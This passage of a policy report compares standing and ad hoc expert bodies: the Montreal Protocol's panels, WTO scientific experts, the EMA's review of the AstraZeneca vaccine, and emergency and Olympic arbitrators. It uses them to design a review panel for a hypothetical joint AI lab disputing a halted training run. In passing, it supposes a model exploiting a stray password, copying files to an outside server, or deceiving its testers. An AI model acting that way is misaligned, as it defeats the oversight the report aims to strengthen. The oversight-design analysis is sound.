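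If TEAP finds that a member has a conflict of interest, it can exclude them from decisions on the topic, or from the discussion as well, though they may still answer questions. Disagreements go first to consultation and then, if necessary, to an outside mediator, and neither step has a deadline. Excluding a member from one topic against their will takes three quarters of the other members, while dismissing them takes only two thirds of TEAP. Either majority would be hard to reach for a panel with a week to rule.

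Members of a standing panel can also come from countries with a stake in the case. TEAP (2009) lists experts from the United States and Israel on the methyl bromide committee, when both countries were still asking for exemptions. In 2024 the committee's 18 members came from 15 countries, none was Canadian, and nobody withdrew from the review. A five-member joint lab would find it harder to seat a panel with no nationals of A or B, unless it recruited from outside its membership.

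### The dispute over methyl bromide

The panels had to fix their procedures after disagreements. For 2005, the first year of the ban in developed countries, parties submitted more than 140 requests to exempt 18,704 tonnes of methyl bromide. The subject was so contentious that they held an extraordinary meeting in 2004, where critical uses were the key issue, according to the parties' meeting report. The parties eventually allowed about 16,050 tonnes. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, called the result a "poisonous exemption" and reported that rich countries had won it by arguing that the gas had no economically viable substitute.

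Some of the argument was about the reviewers. IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, reported that a working group on the committee's procedures and terms of reference planned to meet again for two days before the annual meeting that November. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on establishment and organisation of assessment panels* lists the reforms that followed, including new working procedures in 2004, guidelines on disclosing interests in 2006 and the fuller rules of 2012, which came more than 20 years after the panels began work.

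Parties still question TEAP's work. At a meeting in July 2025, one delegate doubted some of the estimates behind an earlier study of the treaty's funding needs, and others asked TEAP to show its calculations in order to build credibility, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the forty-seventh meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2025). A joint lab's panel would probably face similar complaints in its first case, and could answer them better if it had already published its methods.

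### Evidence from the country that wants the exemption

The methyl bromide committee mostly judges documents. It depends on the applicant for facts about the crop, local rules, alternatives and costs, and for answers to its questions. This dependence is most clearly a weakness for figures on stocks of the gas, because a country should not get an exemption if existing stocks are sufficient.

The parties allowed the United States 9,553 tonnes for 2005. The US report to the parties did not state how much was in stock at the start of that year. According to figures posted on the EPA's website in September 2006 and reproduced by TEAP, American companies held stocks of 12,994 tonnes for 2004 and 9,974 tonnes for 2005. Reviewers needed the stock figure to judge whether growers could have done without new supplies, though the total alone does not prove that they could, because private owners may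 have been keeping some of the gas for other customers or for exempt uses.

The problem continued after the large exemptions ended. In 2024 the committee estimated that unreported stocks worldwide might total about 1,000 tonnes, roughly 350 times Canada's request. By 2026 requests had stopped, but TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions surveys that found unreported uses, and research from China suggesting unexplained emissions of 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year.

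The panels know about these gaps partly because they can compare governments' reports with measurements of the air. No similar outside measurement exists for a half-trained model, so none would reveal that the joint lab's staff had left out a log. Reviewers could, however, run the checkpoint themselves, which would be closer to sampling the air than to reading a government's report. A panel that received only documents would, like the methyl bromide committee, have to trust the people whose work was in dispute.

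### What a permanent panel can do better

The main advantage of a standing panel is that members can settle its methods before anyone knows whom they will favour. The methyl bromide committee works from standard presumptions, such as how much gas a given treatment should need. It reviews these continually, but can't change them for a new round unless the parties approved the change at the previous year's meeting. A and B could also agree in advance on how many attempts a break-in test requires and how to check a simulated network for stray passwords. B would then have little basis for claiming that the panel had invented a standard to suit A.

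Members of a permanent panel also remember earlier cases. Two of the co-chairs who led the committee's soil work in 2009 still led the whole committee in 2024, and a third was still a member. When Canada applied, they could compare its request with nearly two decades of earlier ones, and used the last approved amount as their baseline. Reviewers who had followed a joint lab's previous runs could likewise tell whether a jump from no successes to six was unusual.

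The fire suppression committee's work on halon 1301, a gas for putting out fires in aircraft, shows how this continuity can improve a method. In 2022 the committee's model estimated markedly lower emissions than air measurements indicated for 2010–2016 and 2018–2020. In 2024 the committee presented a version that added emissions from halon used to make other chemicals. By 2026 it reported that its model compared well with measurements through 2024. A new group might have found the same explanation, but would first have had to build or learn the model.

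Permanent staff reduce set-up time too. The Ozone Secretariat already knows where to send a request, holds the past reports and publishes members' declarations. Experts picked for a single World Trade Organization dispute start with much less in common. A standing panel can also build trust through routine work, because governments see its reports before they receive one they dislike. The Ozone Secretariat lists 23 tasks for TEAP in 2026, though some apply only if a country makes a request. A joint lab might go years without a contested halt, so its panel would also need routine work. It could review the tests for each new run, which would keep reviewers familiar with the lab's tools.

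### Does permanence make the panels slow?

The obvious objection to this model is that TEAP works to the calendar of the annual meeting it answers to. An early decision by the parties on "essential" uses, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, required countries to apply for halons at least six months before the meeting and for other chemicals at least nine months before. TEAP had to report at least three months before the meeting. Anyone who misses the current January deadlines normally waits until the following year's meeting, unless an emergency route applies.

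In Canada's case, the committee agreed on 2.85 tonnes by day 50, and the figure never changed. The remaining 232 days, 82% of the total, went on publishing, consulting and waiting for the annual meeting in Bangkok. There was little reason to hurry, because the exemption covered 2025 and the decision arrived two months before the year began. An ad hoc panel on Canada's strawberries would have had to be appointed first, and would then have had to wait for the same meeting.

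Fifty days would still be far too long for A and B. The committee spent some of that time waiting for a meeting date, but the published dates don't show how much. TEAP also relies on volunteers with other jobs. In 2024 every committee member could discuss the request, but only those who had travelled to Vietnam helped form the consensus. Permanent seats therefore did not make members available at short notice. A joint lab would have to pay reviewers to be on call and let the panel rule with some members absent or joining by video.

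The evidence suggests that the delays came from the calendar, part-time members and, for CFC-11, the difficulty of the question. It gives little reason to think the panels were slow because they were permanent. But it doesn't show that a standing panel would be fast, because the parties didn't need an answer within days in any of these cases.

The parties have also sometimes been slower than the experts. TEAP delivered a report on future supplies of halon in 2020, but the pandemic disrupted the parties' meetings and the working group did not take it up until July 2022. A joint lab whose members had to meet before a finding took effect could lose days in the same way, even if its panel ruled overnight. The agreement could avoid this by letting the finding take effect immediately unless the members voted to set it aside.

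## How do experts chosen for a single WTO dispute work, and how fast are they?

When one country restricts imports of another's beef or avocados on health grounds, the exporting country can take the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO forms a tribunal for each dispute, and the tribunal then looks for scientists to advise it, since the WTO keeps no permanent body of them. In two disputes fourteen years apart, each tribunal took 119 days to choose its experts after adopting rules for consulting them. A and B could wait about 12 days.

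### Who rules and who advises

A WTO "panel" is a tribunal, usually of three adjudicators who specialise in trade law and policy. Scientists answer the adjudicators' questions but do not rule on the dispute. Under Article 13 of the WTO's dispute rules, the adjudicators may seek information and technical advice from any person or body they choose, and may reject whatever they receive.

Article 13 also lets panels ask an expert review group for a written report on a scientific or technical fact. Appendix 4 sets the terms. Members need professional standing in the field and serve as individuals. Officials of the disputing governments can't take part, and citizens of those countries normally need both sides' consent. The group sends the parties a draft for comment, and its final report is advisory.

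Disputes over food safety and plant or animal health also come under a separate treaty, the SPS (sanitary and phytosanitary) Agreement. Under its Article 11.2, adjudicators should seek advice from experts they choose in consultation with the parties whenever a dispute raises scientific or technical issues.

No tribunal had set up a formal review group by August 2022, according to the WTO's Analytical Index, a guide to how tribunals have applied the rules. Tribunals consult individual scientists instead. Marceau and Hawkins (2012), in *Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement*, attribute this to cost, efficiency and the wish to hear a range of opinions. The adjudicators then have to reconcile those opinions themselves. In a dispute over hormones in beef, they generally followed the majority of their six experts. When the experts were too divided, the adjudicators took the view that was most specific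 to the question or best supported. Adjudicators who can't read a training log would struggle to weigh engineers' conflicting opinions about it in this way.

The experts may not answer the legal question for the tribunal. In a dispute over Australia's restrictions on apples from New Zealand, the tribunal asked its experts whether a milder rule, admitting only mature apples without symptoms of disease, would give Australia the protection it wanted. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO tribunals, had reservations about this. It held that experts could help estimate the risk under the milder rule, but only the tribunal could decide whether that risk met Australia's standard.

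Adjudicators also can't use experts to make a party's case for it. In a dispute between the United States and Japan, a tribunal ruled against Japan partly because the tribunal's experts had pointed to a less restrictive way of testing imports. The United States had never argued for that method, so the Appellate Body found that the tribunal had erred. The rule is fair to a country defending a trade restriction, but a joint lab shouldn't copy it. If reviewers looking for a stray password find that the model has been copying files to an outside server, they should report it even if neither A nor B has raised it.

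### Mexico's avocados

In 2015 Costa Rica restricted imports of fresh Mexican avocados to keep out avocado sunblotch viroid, a pathogen that attacks avocado trees. One concern was that seeds from fruit sold for eating might end up in the ground and spread the disease. Mexico replied that more than 20 years of trade had produced no reported cases.

The two countries disagreed about whether the tribunal needed scientists. The WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2022* records that Mexico considered the dispute fundamentally scientific and technical, while Costa Rica considered it highly legal and wanted the tribunal to settle it alone. The tribunal decided to consult experts because it lacked the knowledge to assess the facts. It later found that Costa Rica's risk assessment had too little scientific basis, as Shields (2022) reported in *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica over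 avocados*. A joint lab should expect the same argument, because a member with weak evidence but a good reading of the agreement would prefer a tribunal that doesn't consult scientists.

On 22 October 2019 the adjudicators asked three organisations for names of experts. The replies took 13, 27 and 44 days, and the organisation that took 27 days had found nobody. In late November the adjudicators wrote to three more regional plant health bodies. They ended up with 19 names, and 15 of those people were willing and available.

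Each candidate had to declare financial and professional interests, family ties, membership of campaigning groups and public statements on the subject. The tribunal's rules, published in the WTO's *Costa Rica – Measures Concerning the Importation of Fresh Avocados from Mexico* (2022), let both countries raise "compelling objections" to anyone on the list. The tribunal sent out the list on 16 January 2020, received objections on 31 January and replies on 7 February, and chose three experts a week later. They included a Spanish professor who had chaired an international group on viroid classification and a plant-health official from Argentina.

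The rules then provided for written questions, some of which the parties could suggest. The experts would answer in writing, the parties would comment, and then the parties and the adjudicators could question the experts in person. The experts could see the parties' evidence in confidence and ask for more facts, but only through the adjudicators. The rules did not provide for the experts to test any fruit.

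| Step | Date | Days since Mexico asked for a tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico asks for a tribunal | 22 November 2018 | 0 |
| WTO members agree to form one | 18 December 2018 | 26 |
| The parties agree on three adjudicators | 16 May 2019 | 175 |
| Adjudicators decide to consult experts | 18 October 2019 | 330 |
| Adjudicators choose the experts | 14 February 2020 | 449 |
| Planned meeting with the experts | 2 June 2020 | 558 |
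| Actual meeting with the experts, by video | 15 and 18 December 2020 | 754–757 |
| The WTO publishes the report | 13 April 2022 | 1,238 |

WTO rules generally give a tribunal six months from its appointment to send the parties its final report. In urgent cases, including those about perishable goods, Article 12.8 sets a target of three months. One tribunal was handling a dispute over avocados, which are perishable, but it mentioned only the six-month rule in a WTO notice (2019). It sent the notice on 15 November, a day before the six months ran out, to explain that the dispute was too complex to finish in time. It had not yet chosen any experts and hoped to finish in the second half of 2020.

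The pandemic accounts for 196 days of what followed. Costa Rica's delegates couldn't travel to Geneva in June, and the two governments then disagreed about whether to meet by video, in writing or partly in person. Without that delay, publication would still have taken well over 1,000 days. Choosing the experts probably added little to the total, because the parties were exchanging written arguments until three weeks before the choice. Nobody had a reason to hurry the search, so the 119 days are a poor guide to how fast a determined tribunal could choose experts.

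Collecting experts' names and checking who was free took 90 days, and objections took 29. A roster would remove most of the search but not the objections. Both governments had two weeks to comment on 15 people, though, and could have done it in two days. Appointing the adjudicators took 149 days, longer than either stage, because Mexico and Costa Rica had to agree on them. The head of the WTO can make the appointments if a party asks. A joint lab would also need someone who can appoint adjudicators, preferably without waiting for a request.

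At the joint lab's hypothetical rate of $20 million a day, the 449 days before the experts were in place would have cost almost $9 billion. The fastest organisation took one day longer to suggest names than A and B would have for the whole set-up.

### Hormones in beef

A tribunal can lose far more time by choosing its experts badly than it spends looking for them. The European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. It lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998, and the United States and Canada won permission to retaliate with trade sanctions. In 2003 the EC, citing new studies, adopted a law that made the ban permanent for one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and provisional for the other five. The EC argued that it now complied with WTO rules and that the sanctions had to stop.

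The tribunal therefore had to consider whether the science supported the new ban. Much of the argument concerned the work of JECFA, a standing committee of scientists that two UN agencies run to assess additives and drug residues in food. JECFA had assessed all six hormones, and international standards for five of them were based on its work. The EC considered that work outdated and insufficient, and openly challenged it in its own assessment.

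According to the WTO Appellate Body's report in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the adjudicators adopted their rules on experts on 25 November 2005 and asked three international bodies, including JECFA's own secretariat, for names. Eleven people were available, and the EC objected to those who had worked on JECFA's assessments. The adjudicators then asked the parties for names, which brought the total to 71. Forty were available, and 35 sent in their details. All but one of the candidates drew an objection from at least one party.

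On 24 March 2006 the adjudicators named six experts, including Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, who had both sat on JECFA for years. When JECFA reassessed three of the hormones in 1999, Boisseau chaired the session and Boobis was one of two rapporteurs, who help write the committee's report. The EC asked the adjudicators to drop both men. The adjudicators refused, reasoning that people who knew JECFA's assessments could best explain them and that good scientists change their minds when new evidence appears. Canada later argued that excluding such people would leave too few experts to cover every field.

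The Appellate Body rejected the EC's other objections. Boisseau had told the French Senate in 1996 that the natural hormones were safe, but he was talking about treating sick animals, not promoting growth. Boobis had received money from drug companies, but the EC offered no evidence that those companies had links to makers of the hormones or other veterinary drugs. The Appellate Body also expected experts to hold views on their subject, even very strong ones. TEAP's conflict-of-interest rules are similar.

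The link to JECFA was different. The test was whether the facts, objectively established, were likely to affect an expert's independence or gave rise to "justifiable doubts" about it. The tribunal had asked Boisseau and Boobis whether the EC's assessment was adequate, although that assessment criticised work they had helped to produce. The Appellate Body considered that anyone in that position would naturally compare the two assessments and defend their own, when the question was whether the EC's evidence could support its conclusions.

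Their answers confirmed this. Boisseau measured the EC's evidence against the daily intake limits that JECFA had set. At the meeting with the experts, the United States asked whether scientists knew enough to assess the five provisionally banned hormones. Boobis, speaking for JECFA, replied that "in our view we had enough information to complete a risk assessment". The tribunal relied on both men's opinions in its ruling. The Appellate Body held that the tribunal had denied the EC a fair process and failed in its duty to assess the matter objectively.

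That did not automatically invalidate everything the two experts had influenced. Marceau and Hawkins explain that the Appellate Body said it was hard to separate their testimony from the rest of the tribunal's analysis. It reversed the tribunal's findings on both the permanent and the provisional bans after separately faulting how the tribunal had applied the SPS Agreement. In October 2008, nearly three years after the search for experts began, the three governments still had no ruling on whether the new ban complied with the rules. The Appellate Body told them to start another proceeding to get one.

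A standing panel at a joint lab could have the same problem. If its members reviewed the tests for every new run, they might have approved the simulated network that B now calls faulty, and they would then be judging their own work, as Boisseau and Boobis were. The Appellate Body objected partly because the tribunal had asked the two experts to do much more than explain what JECFA had done. This suggests that a member who had approved the test could still explain it to the reviewers as a witness, while someone else decided whether it was faulty.

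### Appeals to an empty court

The Appellate Body no longer hears appeals because the United States blocked new appointments and the last member left in November 2020. The encyclopedia entry *Appellate Body* lists all seven seats as vacant. A losing country can still file an appeal, but with nobody to hear it, the tribunal's ruling does not become final. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* calls this an appeal "into the void".

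Panama took this route in January 2025. Four years earlier, Costa Rica had complained about Panama's restrictions on Costa Rican strawberries, dairy products, meat, pineapples, plantains and bananas. Panama argued that the restrictions were provisional because the scientific evidence was insufficient, which is close to what A would probably argue about a halt. The tribunal rejected that argument in December 2024, according to The Tico Times' *WTO Rules in Favor of Costa Rica in Trade Dispute Against Panama* (2024). Panama notified the WTO (2025) of its appeal about seven weeks later. The US trade representative's office lists the case as pending on its page *Measures concerning the importation of certain products from Costa Rica*.

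Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitration instead. By the end of 2023 this group had 26 members, including the European Union and China but not the United States. Mexico and Costa Rica made a similar agreement for the avocado case in May 2020, while waiting to meet the experts. The WTO adopted the tribunal's report about seven weeks after publishing it.

A joint lab could have the same problem as the WTO if its agreement let an appeal suspend a finding and let any one member block appointments to the appeal body. A could then lose the argument about the password and still keep the run stopped indefinitely. Making findings take effect immediately or letting someone outside the dispute fill empty seats would prevent this.

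### What happens when a party withholds evidence

WTO adjudicators can ask for information, but they can't search an office or seize a computer to get it. Under Article 13, members "should respond promptly and fully" to these requests, and the Appellate Body has interpreted "should" as a duty. If a party refuses, the adjudicators can take the refusal into account and assume that the missing information would have hurt that party's case.

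Even cooperative parties can take weeks to hand over data. When several countries challenged Australia's law on plain packaging for tobacco, Australia asked the tribunal on 10 November 2014 to help it get the data behind a report that the Dominican Republic had relied on. The Dominican Republic agreed to provide some of the material but needed a formal request from the tribunal to obtain the rest from private companies. The tribunal made that request on 20 November, and the last of the data arrived on 12 December, 32 days after Australia had asked. Ukraine didn't object to handing over its own data in the same case, but the accompanying computer code arrived in instalments over about three weeks.

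A supplier may also attach conditions that a tribunal can't accept. In a copyright dispute, an American organisation that manages music rights gave WTO arbitrators some of the information they wanted, on condition that its lawyers could check any public document for leaks before publication. The arbitrators thought this condition might apply to their own ruling, so they did without the information. A company that supplies technology to a joint lab could easily make the same demand.

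Adverse inferences suit trade disputes better than safety disputes. If staff who side with B withhold the logs, reviewers could assume that the logs support A and leave the halt in place. A mistake there would leave the run idle for some days. But if A refuses to share the intelligence behind its fears and reviewers assume it is worthless, they might restart a dangerous run when A had other reasons for secrecy. The agreement should therefore make reviewers slower to draw conclusions from a halting state's refusal, perhaps by first letting one reviewer with a security clearance see the material. It should also limit how long A can rely on evidence that nobody else may see, or any member could stop a run by claiming to have some.

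Reviewers would usually do better to have the evidence already, because they can decide a dispute from inferences and still not know whether the model used the password.

### The Permanent Group of Experts

The WTO does have one standing body of experts that can make binding findings. Its agreement on subsidies, the payments and tax breaks governments give to industry, created a Permanent Group of Experts with five independent members. A tribunal can ask the group whether a measure is a prohibited subsidy, such as a payment that depends on exports. The group must then review the evidence, hear the accused government and report its conclusions, which the tribunal must accept "without modification".

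No tribunal had used this arrangement by 2012, according to Marceau and Hawkins, though it looks like a good model for A and B, with members already in place, a narrow question and a binding answer. They presume that having to accept the group's conclusions, which would amount to legal rulings, deterred adjudicators. Referral was optional, so adjudicators could keep the decision for themselves by not asking. They may also have felt little need for help, because whether a subsidy is prohibited is largely a question of trade law, which they already know.

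Adjudicators in a dispute over a checkpoint would need technical help much more, so a technical panel might not be neglected in the same way. Still, the group's history shows the risk of making a standing panel's work depend on someone who would lose power by calling on it. A joint lab could send every contested halt to its panel automatically. It could also limit binding findings to technical facts, so that whoever interprets the agreement would have less reason to avoid consulting the panel.

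Another standing committee deals with how customs officers should value goods, and every WTO member may have a seat on it. A tribunal only has to consider this committee's report, yet none had asked for one by 2012 either. The binding effect of the subsidy group's findings may therefore not fully explain why tribunals had not used that group.

### The case for choosing experts afresh

The best argument for ad hoc experts is that nobody knows what the next dispute will be about. By May 2012, the WTO had seated tribunals in 206 disputes. The tribunals had consulted scientific experts in at least 13 of these, which covered salmon, apples, shrimp, asbestos, genetically modified crops and hormones in beef. A permanent panel small enough to afford would probably not have included a specialist in viroids, and if it had, that specialist could have waited decades for a case. The avocado tribunal listed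 the fields it needed, from the growing and transport of the fruit to the international standards for plant health, and looked for experts in them.

Disputes at a joint lab would vary less than WTO disputes. Many would involve a suspicious test result, and engineers with similar skills could check most of those. But a halt over a model's help with biological weapons would need biologists, and a halt over signs that a model was deceiving its testers would need people who study deception in models. Ad hoc selection would be most useful for adding these specialists, even if a standing panel handled the common tests.

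Choosing experts for one case also gives the disputing governments a say. Mexico and Costa Rica could question every name before the adjudicators decided, which might make a government more willing to accept an answer it dislikes. But in the hormones dispute, the parties objected to all but one of the candidates, and the tribunal could appoint six people only because it didn't need the parties' consent. Marceau and Hawkins quote the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn, who pointed out that the best experts have usually published their views, so one side or the other will object to them. If both sides had a veto, the tribunal might be left with experts who had never taken a position on the relevant questions.

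In an earlier WTO case over the same hormones, each party named one expert and the tribunal chose the others. This method could be much faster. A and B could each name an engineer on the day of the challenge, and the two engineers could start reading logs while someone else found neutral experts. The two would probably disagree about what the six successes meant, but they might quickly agree that the password had been in the file.

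An ad hoc panel is also harder to capture. A company or government can spend years befriending the members of a permanent body, offering them research money or helping to place its former employees there. It can't do that with experts who haven't been chosen yet, but it can try to influence whoever suggests them. In the avocado case, Mexico had proposed two of the three organisations that the tribunal approached first. In the hormones case, JECFA's secretariat helped to supply candidates for a dispute about JECFA's own work. A joint lab that used ad hoc experts would need to watch whoever suggests them as closely as the experts themselves.

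Temporary experts cost nothing between disputes, but they may be busy when one starts. Only 40 of the 71 people suggested in the hormones case were available, even though the work was spread over months. Marceau and Hawkins report that tribunals have had trouble getting experts, possibly because the pay is low, and that people apparently accept mainly for the prestige. A joint lab that wanted engineers within a day or two would probably have to pay them to be on call, as it would a standing panel, and so lose much of the saving.

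## Which expert bodies have ruled within days, and how?

The Montreal Protocol's panels and the WTO's tribunals took months or years, but nobody was pressing them to rule within days. Other bodies work to deadlines of days or weeks, though most are courts or councils of governments. The closest parallel to a contested AI halt is from March 2021, when a standing committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had to judge a safety concern about a vaccine that some governments had stopped using and others had not.

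### The AstraZeneca vaccine

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union, and its safety committee, PRAC, reviews possible side effects. On 7 March 2021 Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because one recipient had died with multiple blood clots and another was in hospital with a clot in the lungs. Four more countries suspended the same batch. EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), a notice of 10 March, cited 22 reports of clots among 3 million vaccinated people, a rate no higher than in the general population.

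Denmark paused all use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 11 March 2021. The European Medicines Agency said the same day that countries could keep using it during the review. Germany's vaccine institute agreed that nothing so far linked the vaccine to a death in Denmark (Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*, 2021). Four days later the institute reported more clots in the veins that drain the brain than chance would explain, and Germany suspended the vaccine too.

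Most of the dates below come from the European Medicines Agency's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021), the committee's working record.

| Date in 2021 | Step | Days since Austria's suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Austria suspends one batch | 0 |
| 8 March | A first analysis finds no increase in clots overall | 1 |
| 11 March | Denmark pauses the vaccine; Belgium circulates a report on the possible side effect | 4 |
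| 12 March | Belgium confirms that the concern needs a full review | 5 |
| 13 March | Norway reports three young people with brain clots and low platelets | 6 |
| 15 March | Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspend the vaccine | 8 |
| 16 March | The committee holds a preparatory meeting | 9 |
| 18 March | The committee announces its first finding | 11 |
| 29 March | An ad hoc group of specialists meets remotely for five and a half hours | 22 |
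| 7 April | The committee adopts its second finding | 31 |

The European Medicines Agency issued the first finding a week after Denmark's pause and three days after Germany's. It confirmed that vaccinated people were not getting more clots overall and that no batch was at fault, but said the vaccine might be associated with very rare clots with low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. A causal link was possible but unproven, and the committee judged that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks.

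### What the committee already had

The committee could work this fast largely because it already had much of the evidence. EMA runs EudraVigilance, a database of suspected side effects, and a search on 11 March found 269 reports of clots after this vaccine, 224 of them from the United Kingdom. EMA also had the trial results and animal studies from its authorisation of the vaccine six weeks earlier. AstraZeneca's monthly safety report was due on 15 March, so the committee told the company to include a review of clots. British regulators sent their own analysis on 16 March.

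Heart, blood and nerve specialists read the histories of 27 selected patients. National regulators also sent cases directly, including eight brain clot cases that had missed the cut-off for the database search. All eight patients were women aged 22 to 46, and seven had low platelets.

These details mattered because the first comparison had used too broad a category. The total number of clots was lower than doctors would expect among so many people, which was reassuring, but a rare kind of clot could become much more common without visibly changing that total. After the reports from Norway and Germany, the committee examined the rare kind. It calculated that about 1.35 brain clots should have occurred by chance among people under 50 within 14 days of vaccination, but doctors had reported 12.

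If such clots occur independently and the expected number is really 1.35, the chance of seeing 12 or more is about 1 in 45 million. EMA warned that the background rate was hard to estimate, and published figures differ severalfold. But even if the true expected number were three times as high, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000. The 12 reports were therefore strong evidence that something was wrong, though they could not show how the vaccine might cause the clots.

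The joint lab's reviewers could make the same early mistake. If A and B ask only whether the new checkpoint scores higher than earlier ones across all cyber tests, the reviewers could miss a jump in one skill because the average looks normal. A narrow question speeds up a ruling, but a panel held strictly to the 11 March question could have cleared the vaccine and looked no further. Reviewers therefore need permission to say that the members have asked the wrong question.

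The committee was permanent, but it also drew on an ad hoc expert group. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*, the group that met on 29 March covered blood and heart diseases, infections, virology, neurology, immunology and epidemiology. EMA asked it about plausible mechanisms, risk factors and missing data. Nine days later the committee concluded that the unusual clots were a very rare side effect. By then it had data on 62 brain clots and 24 clots in abdominal veins among roughly 25 million vaccinated people, according to *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022).

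### Who resumed

The committee had no power to restart national vaccination campaigns, but most governments that had paused followed its first finding quickly. *Planning and Organization of the COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*, a comparison of eight countries, records that Romania, France, Germany and Italy resumed on 19 March, the day after the committee announced its finding. Spain followed on 24 March and Sweden on 25 March. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) counted 19 countries that paused and later resumed.

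Denmark and Norway never resumed using the AstraZeneca vaccine and moved to other vaccines, with Denmark dropping it permanently on 14 April. Finland paused for the first time after EMA's finding, according to PBS's *AstraZeneca vaccinations resume in Europe after blood clot scare*. Several governments that resumed gave the vaccine only to older people, and on 31 March Germany restricted it to over-60s and priority groups. EMA maintained that the benefits outweighed the risks at every age.

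These governments had the same evidence but chose differently because a pause would do more harm in some countries than in others. Pugh and colleagues list three factors that affect this harm: how many people would be vaccinated later, how likely those people were to die if infected, and how widely the virus was circulating. A country with other vaccines in stock and few infections had less to lose by stopping. Denmark was in this position, much like a joint lab that has other good work for its chips.

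The committee had nevertheless gone beyond the scientific question of whether the vaccine caused rare clots. Whether the benefits outweighed that risk for a 30-year-old in Copenhagen depended partly on circumstances in Denmark and how much risk Danes would accept.

The pauses seem to have done little lasting damage to confidence. Jain and Lorgelly found first-dose uptake 0.52% lower in countries that paused than in countries that did not, a difference well within chance. People who missed an appointment that week still went longer without protection, which the study did not try to measure.

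### Emergency arbitrators

Companies often agree to have private arbitrators settle their disputes, but forming a tribunal can take weeks or months. Arbitration institutes therefore offer an emergency arbitrator, one person who can order temporary measures in the meantime. The institute picks this person after the dispute begins, so the appointment is ad hoc even though the institute is permanent.

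The Arbitration Institute of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce (SCC) aims to appoint an arbitrator within 24 hours of an application. It did so within 12 hours for all three applications in 2025, according to Daily Jus' *Clear Eyes, Fast Tracks* (2026). Its staff watch a dedicated mailbox on evenings and weekends. The arbitrator then has five days to decide. Lowther and Hummelmose (2026), in *SCC Practice Note*, report that arbitrators met this deadline in 8 of 10 cases from 2023 to 2025 and took 5.3 days on average. The two late decisions took six and eight days. From 2019 to 2022, arbitrators met the deadline in only 54% of cases.

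The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) allows more time. It aims to appoint an arbitrator within two days, and the arbitrator then has 15 days from receiving the file to issue an order. A&O Shearman's *ICC 2026 Rules* notes that the latest revision of the rules kept both periods. ICC's *Emergency Arbitrator Proceedings* (2019), a task force report, covers the first 80 applications, 70 of which led to an order. Arbitrators issued 33 of the orders within the 15 days, another 32 by day 19 and the last five later, with the slowest taking 30 days.

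Emergency arbitrators work quickly because they leave the main dispute undecided. The ICC task force states that an emergency arbitrator makes no binding finding on disputed facts. The arbitrator usually asks whether the applicant has a reasonable case, whether waiting would cause harm that money can't repair, whether the matter is urgent, and whether the order would be proportionate. In one Stockholm case about a competing business, the arbitrator wrote that emergency proceedings did not allow a full examination of the allegations.

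B would probably lose under this test. It would ask for training to resume at once, but most of what it loses by waiting is money, and A could reply that the harm A fears is permanent. Failure to show irreparable harm was also the most common problem for applicants in Stockholm, where arbitrators found no risk of it in six of the nine commercial cases. The halt would stand, and whether the model had used the password would still be unknown.

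An emergency arbitrator could be more useful to the joint lab for securing evidence. Under the rules described by ICC (2026), when someone might destroy evidence, for example, an arbitrator can order a party not to frustrate the proceedings before that party has heard of the application. In a Stockholm case over the right to buy a product, the claimant asked for a document on the third day and got it the same day. An arbitrator with similar powers could order the lab's staff to copy the logs and open the checkpoint to reviewers on the evening of the challenge.

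Stockholm decisions bind the parties, but they also expire if nobody starts the main arbitration within 30 days or if a full tribunal doesn't have the case within 90. A joint lab could put a similar limit on any provisional ruling, so that the members can't make a quick finding permanent by neglecting the fuller review.

### The Olympic division

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), based in Lausanne, has set up a temporary tribunal at every Olympic Games since 1996, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics*. An athlete barred from an event needs a ruling before it starts. Under the rules in CAS's *Ad Hoc Division*, a panel must decide within 24 hours of an application, unless the division's president extends the time in exceptional circumstances.

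The CAS ad hoc division does most of its preparation in advance. CAS publishes a list of arbitrators before the opening ceremony, and everyone on it must be at the Games and available at any time. One Games had twelve arbitrators, supported by CAS lawyers and three secretaries (ArbitralWomen's *The CAS Ad Hoc Division*). When an application arrives, the president chooses three arbitrators from the list, or just one. The parties have no say in the choice, but they can challenge an arbitrator's independence, and the president rules on the challenge immediately.

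In the terms used for the joint lab, this is a roster whose members have already set aside time to serve, so the kind of search for members that delayed the WTO's avocado tribunal is finished before the first event.

The panel can announce its result first and give the reasons later. It can also decide part of a dispute and send the rest to the slower CAS procedure, where the same arbitrators continue the case. They don't have to learn the case twice, but they may defend their own hurried ruling, as two of the experts in the hormones dispute defended their committee's work.

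A panel can rule quickly on an interim question and leave the main one for later. At the Beijing Games in February 2022, the ad hoc division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) took only days to rule that Kamila Valieva, a 15-year-old Russian figure skater, could keep competing after a positive drug test. It decided only whether to suspend her while the doping charge was pending. CAS did not rule on the charge itself until January 2024.

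Olympic arbitrators must have legal training and experience of sport. They can appoint a scientific expert, but the 24-hour limit would leave little time for laboratory work. The division's record is therefore good evidence that an institution can convene a panel overnight, but it gives little reason to think the panel could test a model by the next morning.

### Detained ships and inspection votes

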